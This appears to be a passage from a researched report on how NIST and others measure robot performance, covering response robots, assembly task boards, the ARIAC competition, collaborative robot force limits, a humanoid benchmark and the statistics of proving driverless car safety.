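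The challenge used NIST's methods to give researchers something to aim for, so DARPA wanted tasks that hardly any robot could do. Bomb squads, by contrast, need tests that show how the robots on sale today differ in performance. NIST could serve both because it had learned to turn a vague ambition, such as "help at a nuclear accident", into apparatus that somebody else could build.

### RoboCup Rescue in 2026

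The competition still uses the courses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, describe the 2026 championship in Incheon, South Korea, where 23 teams competed on ten lanes, many derived from the ASTM tests. The lanes included gravel, stepfields, stairs, doors and a maze. Six of the lanes share a floor plan of 2.4 by 4.8 metres. To make the course harder, the organisers can tilt the middle of four lanes or add barriers that narrow the route to 90 cm.

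Teams typically run four times in each lane over two days. If all 23 teams did so, they would make 920 runs. The best teams advance to a semi-final, in which the organisers join selected lanes into four longer sequences. A shorter final follows the same pattern.

The league now plans a second contest in which every team uses the same robot, a four-legged machine with wheels on its feet from the Chinese company Unitree. NIST declined to define a "standard robot" for buyers, but researchers have a reason to use one, because when every team brings its own hardware, nobody can tell whether a good score came from better software or a better robot. Wang and colleagues argue that with a common machine, differences in scores will more closely reflect differences in software, which teams will have to publish after each championship. The group includes members of the team that won in Incheon with that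 model, so it has some interest in the choice.

### Money from agencies that needed robots

The Department of Homeland Security was the main sponsor of the tests. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* credits the Department of Justice with substantial support, along with the Army Research Laboratory, DARPA, NIST's law enforcement standards office and the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, the Pentagon's body for countering roadside bombs.

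Some of these agencies paid for the tests as a public good, and others paid to find out how particular robots performed. The evaluations of particular robots also helped the tests become standards, because developers first need evidence that a test's results are repeatable and reproducible, which takes many trials on many machines. NIST says that evaluations for a military purchase or a research programme were essential in providing that evidence.

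The robot test programme was small compared with the robot purchases it supported, but NIST does not appear to have published what each sponsor paid. The best available figures come from *Intelligent Systems Division* (2015), an outside review by the National Research Council, then the reviewing arm of the US National Academies. It covers the division that houses the robot team. In fiscal year 2014 the division had about 40 staff and a budget of about $20 million, and work for other agencies made up about 15% of its portfolio. If that share refers to money, the division's outside sponsors paid for roughly $3 million of work that year, and only part of that was for the robot tests.

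The 15% was down from as much as 40% in earlier years. The reviewers attribute the fall to the division's own budget, which had roughly doubled in five years, so the division needed less outside money and could choose its projects. A series of large DARPA projects, including work on translation devices for soldiers, had also ended. Neither change seems to have stopped the robot work.

The tests changed with the sponsors' priorities. In 2005 the subject was search and rescue. Around 2011 the counter-bomb organisation wanted small scouting robots, and NIST built the test in which soldiers throw them over a wall. In 2012 NIST presented draft tests for dealing with vehicle bombs to hundreds of bomb squad commanders in New Mexico. By 2020 Homeland Security and Justice were buying drones, and NIST was testing them. The common method stayed in use throughout. But a test with no current sponsor presumably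 had to wait, which may be one reason so many prototypes took years to reach a ballot.

The robot team was also an exception within its own division, which otherwise concentrated on manufacturing. The National Research Council recommended that the division continue to accept selected work for other agencies, but thought it logical for internal projects to have first claim on staff. A sponsored project in this position needs both a willing sponsor and a host with staff to spare.

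General budget rules were another constraint. In 2012 the White House budget office told agencies to cut travel spending by 30%, and NIST's engineering laboratory froze its travel budget at the 2010 level. The division's staff told the reviewers that these limits were compromising their mission. The limits probably affected the robot team more than most, because it ran exercises in Texas and competitions overseas.

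### What buyers did with the results

The counter-bomb organisation made the first large purchase. It considered nine configurations of very light scouting robot and chose 27 tests to specify what it wanted. Only 10 ground tests were finished standards in June 2011, so at least 17 of the 27 must have been drafts. NIST reports that the organisation initially bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan.

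Trade reports confirm the outline. Shephard's *US prepares micro-UGVs for Afghanistan evaluation* says that four makers each supplied about 100 robots for trials there, ahead of a proposed purchase of some 5,000. Defense Daily reports that one of the four, QinetiQ North America, received $5.3 million for more than 100 robots and spare parts, or at most about $53,000 for each robot with its spares. The organisation used the courses to narrow the field, then bought a few hundred robots and sent them to soldiers before deciding whether to buy thousands, so it did not rely on the courses alone to predict success in Afghanistan.

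Bomb squads around Washington, DC, which were smaller buyers, pooled their efforts in a working group that chose 29 tests for robots that could remove suspicious packages from buses and trains. NIST counted 13 member teams at first and 15 later. A single squad could hardly have justified an evaluation on that scale. The New York fire department used the test courses to work out what it needed from its first robot for search and hazardous materials, and used them again on delivery to check that the robot met the specification.

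For acceptance testing, the second use, NIST suggests that the maker's expert driver repeat the tests with the delivered robot and reach at least 80% of the original scores. Several agencies have made such a test a condition of putting the robot into service. A maker that sent a specially tuned robot to the first evaluation therefore risks having its ordinary product rejected.

NIST's totals for purchases are harder to interpret:

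| Amount | What NIST says the tests did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About $32 million | Specified the purchase of light scouting robots | About 2011 |
| $35 million | Provided "procurement testing" of drones for Homeland Security and Justice | 2020 |
| $70 million | Gave the Air Force comparable data on large bomb disposal robots | 2020–21 |
| More than $60 million | Specified purchases of ground robots | Page updated in 2024 |
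| More than $100 million | Guided purchasing decisions | Undated |
| More than $300 million | Helped inform several purchasing decisions | June 2026 |

The Afghanistan and Air Force purchases alone come to $102 million for ground robots, well above the "more than $60M" that NIST still gave on a page it updated in October 2024. Perhaps nobody revised that sentence, or NIST did not count the Air Force purchase as one specified using the tests. The three named purchases add up to $137 million, so more than half of the $300 million has no named buyer.

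The stated link between the tests and the purchases also gets weaker as the amounts rise. A buyer who writes 27 tests into a tender has clearly used them, but tests that "helped inform" a decision may have had only a small influence on it. The $300 million is best read as the value of purchases in which the tests played some part. The figures don't show what the agencies would have bought without the tests, or whether the robots they did buy worked better.

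### Drivers, drone pilots and copies abroad

A department buys a robot only every few years, but its drivers lose their skill quickly and need regular practice. NIST therefore also offers the courses as a training programme. A typical set has ten tests of five or ten minutes each, and each driver's score is their success rate as a percentage of the expert's. NIST suggests score bands that a user group could adopt for certification, in which drivers below 40% are novices and those at 80% or more are experts. By 2024, more than 250 civilian and military bomb technicians had used the ground tests.

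The drone tests have spread much further. The apparatus is mainly plastic buckets on wooden stands, some facing straight up and others tilted at 45 degrees. Each bucket has a ring inside that the pilot can see in full only when the drone is in the right place with its camera pointing the right way. The pilot follows set flight paths from bucket to bucket. The builder can scale the course by changing the spacing and height together, and the smallest version fits on an indoor basketball court.

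The Federal Aviation Administration requires commercial drone pilots to pass a written exam, but Jacoff points out that it has no practical test of whether they can control the aircraft. NIST's tests filled that gap. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes standards for fire services, cites them in the pilot skill requirements of NFPA 2400, its standard for public safety drones. Two associations for police and other public safety pilots also use the tests. Saidi reports that such organisations have certified thousands of pilots with them and that more than 1,000 people are qualified to run them.

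By Saidi's own account, ASTM had still not finished standardizing the drone tests in June 2026, so the ballot contributed little to their success. It helped that the course is cheap, that pilots need to practise anyway, and that an organisation that already trained pilots was willing to put the tests into its own requirements. Ground robots had no equivalent of the fire-service standard, which may help to explain why the figure for bomb technicians is in the hundreds.

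The first copy of the ground courses outside NIST appeared in 2010 at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas. Others followed in Kobe in 2011, at a German military site in Koblenz in 2012 and at the University of Massachusetts Lowell in 2013. In 2017, Jacoff counted 15 facilities worldwide, including some under construction. Another opened in Dortmund in October 2021. Canada's association of explosives technicians was developing standard training methods for its members. A NATO research group, whose work on testing and metrics Jacoff led, planned to copy the tests of robot arms in several member countries between 2020 and 2023.

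NIST's guide says users can trust data from any participating site. However, when NIST wrote the guide in about 2013 or 2014, all the results in the database came from NIST's own facility or from events that NIST ran. Laboratories abroad had the apparatus, but the database contained no evidence yet that they would get the same scores without NIST staff present.

### What outsiders have checked

Nearly all of these adoption figures come from NIST, and most of the praise comes from people who worked with the programme. The 2021 award profile says agencies spend tens of millions of dollars a year on robots and "rely heavily" on the NIST standards. Its named sources are NIST managers, the sponsor at Homeland Security and a firefighter who had worked with the team for years. It also quotes an unnamed NATO bomb disposal leader who credits the team's work with saving his life "on numerous occasions",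 but this claim is impossible to assess.

The National Research Council had no such ties. Its reviewers found the work on disaster robots "widely well regarded" and called the new test building a unique facility. But they thought the division as a whole relied too much on papers and conferences to publicise its results, and they advised it to aim its publicity at particular groups of users.

But the review covered staff, laboratories and technical quality. The reviewers did not examine purchase records or compare agencies that used the tests with agencies that did not. They were independent, but their source for the claim that the division's work had led to Quince's success at Fukushima was an article in the magazine of ASTM, which publishes the standards.

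The robotics chapters in later reviews cover factory robots. Of the National Academies' reports, *Robotic Systems for Smart Manufacturing* (2017) describes NIST's programme for factory robots as well aligned with the field, and *Advanced Manufacturing Goal* (2025) has a chapter on manufacturing robotics. The assessment for 2014 therefore seems to be the fullest outside review of the response robot tests, and it predates most of the purchases that NIST now counts.

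The reviewers' sharpest warning was that about half of the division's 39 staff could retire within five years, and that it had only one expert in some specialities. The robot tests depended heavily on a small team under one leader, Jacoff, who had run the competition since its first year. Twelve years after the period under review, Wang and colleagues still named him as chair of the ASTM subcommittee.

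## What changed when the customers were factories?

A bomb squad can use a new robot once its crew has learned to drive it, but a factory must first fit a robot arm with a gripper, build fixtures to hold the parts and program the job. A firm that makes small batches has to repeat much of this work for every new product. Saidi lists the high cost of installation among the obstacles to wider use of robots, and notes that 74% of US manufacturers have fewer than 20 employees. For a firm of that size, setting up a capable robot may cost more than the robot saves. NIST therefore tries to measure set-up effort as well as skill in its factory tests.

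The makers were different too. Response robots were barely out of the laboratory when NIST began testing them, whereas industrial arms came from established companies with a standard way to describe part of their performance. ISO 9283, published in 1998, includes a method for measuring how closely an arm returns to the same point. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) gives the example of Universal Robots' UR5 arm, which has a figure of ±0.1 mm. Such precision is valuable when every part is exactly where the arm is programmed to find it, but a buyer can't use the figure to judge whether the arm can find a loose plug and push it into a socket.

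### Assembly task boards

NIST introduced its assembly task boards in 2017 to test that second ability. The robot removes parts from a panel, then fits parts back onto it. NIST's *Assembly Performance Metrics and Test Methods* describes four boards. The first has pegs, gears, electrical connectors and nuts, and the second has pulleys and belts. On the third, the robot weaves loose cables around obstacles and plugs them in. On the fourth, it builds a wire harness, the bundle of cables found inside a car or an appliance. The parts are cheap, ordinary components that laboratories in other countries can buy.

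The score sheet for the first board, by Kimble, Van Wyk and colleagues, in *Robotic Disassembly/Assembly NIST Task board 1 BENCHMARK*, lists 20 parts: three gears, four round rods, four rectangular bars, five connectors and four nuts. The robot earns 2 points for removing each part and 1 for putting it in the tray, up to 60 in total. Assembly is worth up to 120 points. Each part earns 1 point if it at least sits on the board, 2 more if it is seated, and another 3 if it is fully inserted or threaded. An engineer can see from the sheet whether a robot has trouble finding holes or turning nuts.

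Under NIST's general test method, testers move the board and parts to a new random position before every trial and leave them loose on the table. If the robot knocks the board, it has to adjust, and any human help after that point voids the trial. A robot that depends on clamps and exact positions would do badly in this test, even if it worked perfectly in a purpose-built cell. *Performance measures to benchmark the grasping, manipulation, and assembly of deformable objects* (Kimble, Albrecht and colleagues, 2022) describes a later protocol that lets people program the robot by hand but starts the clock first, so programming time counts against the result.

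Kimble, Van Wyk and colleagues ask for 32 trials. The reliability calculation uses the same binomial sum as the response robot tests but produces a number instead of a pass or fail. If a robot inserts a part in m of n trials, the result supports a true success rate of at least p, where p is the largest value for which

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) ≥ 0.95, for i from 0 to m − 1

A robot that succeeds in all 32 trials has shown at least 91% reliability with 95% confidence. With two failures, the figure drops to about 82%. (NIST's instructions call this figure an upper bound, but the formula gives a lower one.)

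Factories can also compare a robot with the worker who does the job now. Kimble, Albrecht and colleagues used published tables of manual assembly times to estimate that a person needs 87 seconds to route and plug in the three cables on the third board. Three NIST colleagues did the task ten times each and averaged 78 seconds. Three people are a small sample for a human standard, and the researchers planned a larger study. But a human time of about 80 seconds is more useful to a factory owner than a score out of 120.

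### Copies that no longer match

Many laboratories have adopted the boards. Saidi names the chip company NVIDIA and Google DeepMind among the organisations that have replicated them. *RAMP* (2023), a rival assembly benchmark, notes that a board with so many distinct parts is hard to build from scratch. The University of Massachusetts Lowell helps with this by selling the first board ready-made.

But users often change the test. The dataset *REASSEMBLE* (2025) uses the first board with redesigned holders for two connectors and without three of the four nuts, which its robot set-up could not handle. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses the second board with its own progress scale, on which a robot that gets a belt onto one of two pulleys scores 0.5. In a NIST competition with a similar belt drive, the same result earned 14 points out of 42, or a third.

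The results also measure different things. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports only on variations of the assembly tasks that resemble the robot's training. In *VE2VF* (2026), the robot learned three tasks on a 3D-printed training set and then attempted eight on a replica of NIST's first board. The second test shows much more about how the robot would handle a new product, but a paper can report either as a result on a NIST board.

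NIST's competitions deal with this by designing a new board each time. Teams receive the design files when the clock starts, and they don't know where the parts will be. Kimble, Albrecht and colleagues report that teams often settle for partial points on belts and cables or skip them. The researchers planned to make points on those sections easier to earn so that more teams would try them. In their design for a future board, the robot would build a harness and use it to power a belt drive, so the finished product would either run or not. In a similar check from a newer set of boards, the *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), the robot assembles a small gearbox in a fixed order and scores points if the gears mesh and the assembly turns freely.

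ASTM is working on a standard for the boards that would accept some variation. *ASTM WK87213* is a draft practice for recording how a laboratory's board and set-up differ from the original. Work began in July 2023, and the drafters had to put it to another vote after a first ballot in 2024. In 2026, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.05 on Grasping and Manipulation* listed two published standards, one for recording the arrangement of a workpiece and one for an apparatus that measures gripping force. It still listed the task board tests among eight proposals, nine years after NIST introduced the first board.

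### A competition with planned breakdowns

NIST's Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), which began in 2017, uses simulation to test whether software can keep a factory cell working when something goes wrong. Teams write the software that controls two robots as they fill orders, for example by placing parts on trays that automated carts take away. GovCIO Media's *NIST Wants Robots to Bounce Back from Their Mistakes* reports that companies gave NIST 36 problems they wanted solved. NIST chose three for the first contest: failing suction grippers, faulty parts and urgent orders.

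NIST's *Agility Challenges* describes a later version with eight kinds of disruption. A gripper may drop a part, or one robot may stop working and the other has to finish its tasks. When sensors stop sending data, the software has to rely on its own record of where everything was. Sometimes there are too few parts to fill an order, and the software should notice this and submit the order incomplete.

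The formula in NIST's *Scoring* combines the quality of the work with speed and cost:

Trial score = cost factor × Σ (priority × efficiency × task score), summed over all orders

In an order for four parts, each correct part earns 3 points, the right tray earns 1, and a perfect set earns a bonus of 4, for a total of 17. If one part is faulty, the robot loses that part's 3 points and the bonus, which leaves 10. If the tray goes to the wrong destination, the order scores zero. Urgent orders count three times as much as ordinary ones.

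The cost factor is proportional to the average cost of all teams' sensors divided by the cost of the team's own. A team whose sensors cost half the average therefore doubles its score. If it works at average speed and one of the four parts it delivers is faulty, it beats a flawless team with average sensors and speed by 20 to 17. Some factories would accept that trade, but one that makes brake parts would not. Because cost and speed are both relative to the other entrants, a score depends on who else entered that year, so it can't serve as a lasting measurement the way "40 degrees" on the stairs can.

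NIST's *ARIAC Results* names the finalists, which NIST's humanoid proposal, described below, would not do. Four teams completed the 2024 finals, and the other rankings since 2019 list three to six. Most teams come from universities, research institutes or small firms, and none come from the large arm makers. Saidi quotes Amazon Robotics as actively implementing ideas from the contest, which suggests that the contest has influenced at least one large user. Denbar Robotics, whose team won in 2019, has also endorsed it. *ARIAC 2025 Registration Open* describes a new scenario in which robots inspect battery cells and assemble them into modules for electric cars, with results due in February 2026.

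### Mobile robots and the second laboratory

ASTM committee F45, which Norton chairs, also covers robots that move around factories and warehouses. Its tests for automated carts include docking, navigation and obstacle avoidance. Some carts carry an arm, which can miss its target if the cart parks slightly out of place. Robotics 24/7's *Mobile Manipulator Performance Standard in Development by ASTM International* describes a proposed test of the simpler case, in which the cart and the arm do not move at the same time. The committee has separate drafts for work in which both move together and for workpieces that shift during the job.

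Walking robots also need a test of how well they keep their balance when pushed. Engineers have long demonstrated this by kicking a robot or shoving it with a hockey stick, but this is a poor measurement because nobody knows how hard the robot was hit. An F45 draft covers such disturbances, and researchers have tried a mechanical impactor that could deliver a controlled push.

Two laboratories may get different results even when they follow a careful procedure. Norton cites an experiment in which researchers ran five robot learning methods as identically as they could in two laboratories, on tasks such as pouring and inserting. The results differed by about 20%. The researchers concluded that absolute scores on such tasks are meaningless and proposed that each laboratory run the other's method alongside its own and report which does better. This works for software, which is easy to send to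 another laboratory, but it is less useful to a factory comparing two arms, because someone would have to ship both.

### Measuring how hard a robot presses on a hand

Some factories use robots beside people without a fence between them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for these collaborative robots, limits the force and pressure they may apply to each part of the body. Robotiq, a gripper maker, cites a maximum contact force of 140 newtons, which is the limit for a trapped hand and about the weight of a 14 kg object.

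Suppose a worker reaches in to straighten a part and the robot traps the worker's hand against the table. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a protocol from a European robot safety project, explains how to reproduce this with an instrument in place of the hand. The robot presses on a pressure-sensitive foil, which lies over a soft pad, a spring and a force sensor (load cell). The pad and spring imitate how the body part gives under pressure. For the hand, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, specifies a spring of 75 N per millimetre, so a force of 140 N compresses it by 140 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.9 mm.

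The two guides together give this procedure:

1. Warm up the robot for an hour and load the final program, tool and workpiece. Switch off any limit on force or speed that is not safety-rated.
2. Fix the instrument to a stiff support at the point where the robot could trap the hand.
3. Run the robot into it. Record the force at least 1,000 times a second and filter out frequencies above 100 Hz.
4. Treat the first half-second as a brief impact and everything after it as clamping, because the two have separate limits.
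5. Do each test three times.

Say the force peaks at 190 N and then settles at a clamping force of 120 N. The clamping force is within the 140 N limit, and the testers compare the peak with the separate limit for brief contact. They also have to check the pressure, because 120 N produces 30 N/cm² when spread over 4 cm² but 480 N/cm² on a 0.25 cm² edge. The robot fails if either force or pressure is too high. The engineers usually lower the force and speed settings first. If the pressure is still too high, they add padding or redesign the tool with a larger contact surface.

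A pass applies to the whole installation, including the tool and the program, so Robotiq can design a gripper to respect the limits but cannot pass the test for a factory. COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program. This is inconvenient for the small-batch factories that NIST wants to help. The task boards and ARIAC reward robots that switch jobs easily, but each switch may require new measurements when the robot works beside a person.

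The insurers have looked for ways to reduce the work. DGUV found in practice that changing the spring altered the measured force only slightly, so it lets testers use the 75 N/mm spring for everything if the robot can't reach the head or neck. The vendor guide *Cobot Safety* is stricter and warns that a sensor set up for the hand does not give valid results for the torso.

The limits are less certain than the measurements. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says they came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on human subjects. But DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes literature searches that supplied the initial limits, followed by a study with the University of Mainz that measured people's pain thresholds. In later work for the insurers, Fraunhofer IFF applied impacts and pinches to more than 100 people and calculated new limits for all 29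 body locations in the specification. The institute has an interest in promoting its own figures as replacements, though its evidence is more direct.

### Required safety tests and optional performance tests

Robotiq points out that ISO/TS 15066 is voluntary, but employers and integrators (the firms that install robots) have strong reasons to follow it. Under European law, whoever puts a collaborative robot system on the market must assess its risks and declare that it complies with machinery law. According to DGUV, a system that follows the harmonised ISO 10218 standards is presumed to comply. The supplier must also give the customer the force and pressure limits for each expected contact. After that, German workplace law requires regular inspections, and DGUV recommends one every year.

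The measurement method has moved into the main standards. ISO (2023) published a separate document on measuring contact forces, ISO/PAS 5672, and *Cobot Safety* reports that compliance testing is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the core standard for robot systems. Sirris, a Belgian research centre, advises testing every robot cell. NIST contributed measurement research to ISO/TS 15066. Saidi also lists among the programme's results updates on collaborative robots to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

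There is no comparable push for performance tests. Kimble, the NIST engineer responsible for the task board drafts, told ASTM International (2023) that the standards would be most useful to academic and industrial research laboratories. Kimble said manufacturers were also among the main users of the boards, but the drafting group was still looking for more of them to take part.

There seems to be no public count of factories that have chosen a robot based on a task board or an F45 test. The way NIST reports its achievements suggests that the number is small. Saidi's presentation cites purchases of emergency robots that the tests helped to inform. For factory robots, it lists copies of the boards, contributions to standards and praise from companies, but no purchases.

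Factories run their own trials, so they have less need for published scores. A robot's result on the first task board also depends on the gripper, cameras and software that someone has added, so an arm maker might reasonably see the score as a measure of somebody else's work. This explanation is partly guesswork, because makers have said little in public about why they don't publish such results. But it fits with the result they do publish, the ISO 9283 figure, which describes the arm alone and on which arms do well.

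### A benchmark for humanoid robots

Makers of humanoid robots can rely less on buyers' own trials, because they promise machines that will do many jobs, including some that nobody has yet tried to give them. Aaron Prather, who directs ASTM's robotics programme, complains in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) that the industry has attracted billions in investment without an agreed measure of what its robots can do, and that "marketing videos have filled the gap."

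NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, published in April 2026, proposes a compact course of basic tasks, most of them adapted from its existing standard tests. Some tasks test walking and handling objects separately, and others combine the two. The robot must also keep track of its whole body while working in a confined space, and show minimal reasoning about the scene and the task. NIST presents these abilities as the least a buyer should expect of a commercial humanoid in a factory, home or hospital. It describes the DARPA Robotics Challenge as the last rigorous comparison of such robots.

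NIST plans to build a limited number of the courses and give them free to participating US makers and established regional test centres. It will also publish the designs, so anyone else can build a physical copy or practise in simulation. A maker that receives a course can test its robot itself or have it tested at NIST or a participating centre. NIST will collect the results under agreements made in advance to protect the makers' intellectual property, then publish aggregated results to show the state of the art.

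When makers test their own robots, different sites need to get the same answer, and this is hard with humanoids. Norton reports that the ISO 9283 procedure, which suits industrial arms, did not give consistent results when researchers applied it to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Saidi cites an estimate that about 90% of the world's humanoid robots come from China, so giving the free courses to US makers could also limit what the results cover. Chinese makers could build the course from the published designs, but they would have to pay for it and decide whether to share their data with a US agency.

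In May 2026 the German institute Fraunhofer IPA presented its own humanoid benchmark, with six criteria. The Robot Report describes it as a benchmark for safety and development, whereas NIST's list of tasks includes no separate measure of safety around people. NIST staff are instead helping to draft an ISO safety standard for industrial robots that must balance actively to stay upright. Humanoid safety and performance may therefore be handled separately, as they were for robot arms.

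In June, Saidi still listed the baseline benchmark among NIST's current and future activities, alongside a challenge in walking and handling objects at the Humanoids 2026 conference. NIST does not appear to have published any results from the benchmark since then. Robot makers are also organising their own tests. AGIBOT, for example, held a competition to compare AI models on real tasks (The Robot Report, *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform*, 2026).

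### Aggregated and named results

The main advantage of aggregated results is that more makers may agree to take part. A company with a new product can find out where it fails without giving a competitor's sales team a number to quote, and NIST gets data it might otherwise never see. If most humanoids can open a door but hardly any can work in a confined space, researchers and funding agencies can use that finding without knowing how each robot performed.

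A buyer can do much less with an average score. Imagine that five robots complete a task in 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 25% of attempts. The average is 60%, which matches only one robot's score. Publishing the full range without names would show that good robots exist, but the buyer would still have to ask each maker for its score and trust the answer. The makers of the two best robots would also lose independent proof that their robots did better than the others.

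Aggregation also makes a false or lucky result harder to catch. If a maker publishes a 95% success rate under its own name, a customer or competitor can build the same course and try to reproduce it. Nobody outside the project can do that with an anonymous result averaged with others, and the problem is worse when makers test their own robots. The response robot sheets mark an abstention against a named robot, but an average doesn't show that any robot skipped the task unless NIST at least reports how many attempted it.

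An intermediate arrangement could follow the response robot events, where only the sponsor saw every robot's name. A car company considering buying a hundred humanoids could ask for similar access under a confidentiality agreement, while the public saw only aggregate results. NIST's proposal mentions protecting "any attribution if needed", which may allow this, but a small factory with no bargaining power would still see only the aggregate results.

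## Why are track tests not enough for driverless vehicles?

Pedestrians and other drivers cannot choose which driverless cars they meet, so someone else has to judge whether a car drives well enough, ideally before it reaches the street. In June 2026, Saidi wrote that American regulators have "no independent way" to evaluate whether the AI in an automated vehicle makes safe driving decisions before the vehicle goes onto public roads.

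A driving version of the staircase test would score vehicles on a fixed set of situations on a closed track, and NIST has begun work on something similar. Such tests can quickly identify a vehicle that drives badly, but they can't show that a vehicle will kill fewer people than human drivers do, because deaths are too rare.

### NIST's attempt to measure driving decisions

NIST held workshops on the subject in 2022 and 2023. The needs that emerged were common language, open data sets and a neutral convener (NIST, 2024). Another set of NIST slides, *Progress on Systems Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, distinguishes testbeds for single components, such as the sensors, from testbeds for the whole vehicle, and argues for studying how the components affect one another. For example, a camera that recognises a pedestrian a third of a second late may do no harm if the planning software brakes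 early, but could kill someone if the software brakes late.

Saidi lists three results from the work so far. At the Smart Road, a closed test road in Virginia, NIST and its partners ran 80 scenarios and collected data on perception, decisions and communications. In a second project, researchers gave the same perception task to five leading models and used their combined output to estimate uncertainty. If four models label an object a cyclist and the fifth labels it a signpost, for example, the prediction should be treated as less certain. The researchers found conditions in which the probability attached to a prediction fell below the safety threshold. The third project used NIST's own test vehicle to measure braking at various speeds and stopping distances.

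These are measurements of parts of the driving task. A newer project, which NIST describes in *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, concerns the decision itself. NIST says two thirds of crashes come from poor decisions, not from a failure to see the hazard. It plans to connect a company's driving software to CARLA, an open-source simulator, which would send the software a simulated street and receive steering and braking commands in return. NIST would not need to see the company's code. The scenarios would come from federal crash data and an existing scenario library, and the evaluation would have four tiers:

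1. During each scenario, measure how close the vehicle comes to a crash.
2. Simulate the next few moments to predict the likely outcome.
3. Afterwards, simulate the alternatives and compare the vehicle's choice with the best one available.
4. Look for the same mistake across many scenarios.

The first tier uses measures such as time to collision. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stopped van 20 metres away has 2 seconds before impact. It can stop in time by slowing at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. If it waits one second before braking, it has 10 metres left and has to brake twice as hard. A crash count would be the same in both cases, because the car stops in time.

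Near misses are far more common than crashes, so scoring them provides more information from the same number of runs. But the scores are useful only if vehicles that do badly on them also crash more often on real roads, and nobody has shown that yet. To check, NIST would need crash rates from several fleets, and as the crash studies below show, only one American operator publishes the necessary mileage. The third tier also depends on NIST's own definition of the best choice, so a cautious vehicle that drives unusually might lose points without being dangerous.

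As with the stair test, NIST leaves the pass mark to others, here regulators and industry. In April 2026 most of the project was still a plan. Physical tests were intended to check whether the simulated scores hold for a real vehicle.

### Three divided by the failure rate

The staged rule for response robots, which takes 10 to 30 repetitions, works because a robot that fails one climb in five is already a poor robot. Fatal crashes are a different matter. Suppose a vehicle has a fatal failure in any given mile with probability p, and that no mile influences another. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a vehicle with exactly that rate would complete it cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

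(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the number of clean miles required is about 3/p. The rule applies to any kind of trial. For a 5% failure rate, it gives 60 trials, close to the 59 clean repetitions that a response robot needs to show 95% reliability.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to American roads. Their human fatality rate, from 2013, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. The first row below is their result, and the other two follow from their formula and their figures for human drivers:

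| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation allows no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below the human rate, requires data on about 96 deaths, which means driving about 8.8 billion miles. That would take the imaginary fleet 400 years. Measuring a safer car's death rate this precisely would take even longer, because there would be fewer deaths per mile.

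Testing on a track does little to reduce the number of trials needed. If a car handled each of NIST's 80 scenarios once without a mistake, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 4% of such scenarios. Even 1,000 flawless runs of each scenario would lower that limit only to about 1 in 27,000, and the limit would not apply to situations outside the 80.

Kalra and Paddock contrast driving with air bag testing. Engineers can measure how fast an air bag inflates across a range of temperatures and then crash a car in the laboratory, because they can define and recreate the conditions in which the bag has to work, but they cannot do this for the conditions on every street. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in advance, and that some uncertainty would remain even with better methods.

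### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, usually with a person ready to take over. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Google's project is now Waymo, a robotaxi company that reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. That is up from just over 220 million through March, a rate of 1.3 million miles in less than three days.

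The total is close to RAND's 275 million. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles without a death. But Waymo's mileage does not establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries, and RAND's benchmark covers all American roads, including rural highways where Waymo does not operate. Waymo's software also changed over the several years in which the miles were driven, while the formula assumes a constant failure rate.

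The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, its rate is 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for humans, a reduction of 82%. Large differences take fewer miles to detect than small ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison by Kusano and colleagues that covered only 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, so Paddock's warning about 10 million miles was too pessimistic for injuries.

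Waymo designed these comparisons and has an obvious interest in the answer. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding cases such as a car scraping a parking barrier or a person driving manually left 736. The researchers read the descriptions of these crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

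Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. At the human rate they would have had about 200, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and Waymo's own figure is almost the same. The researchers' reading of the reports was subjective, but if they had wrongly dismissed 32 crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been about half the human one.

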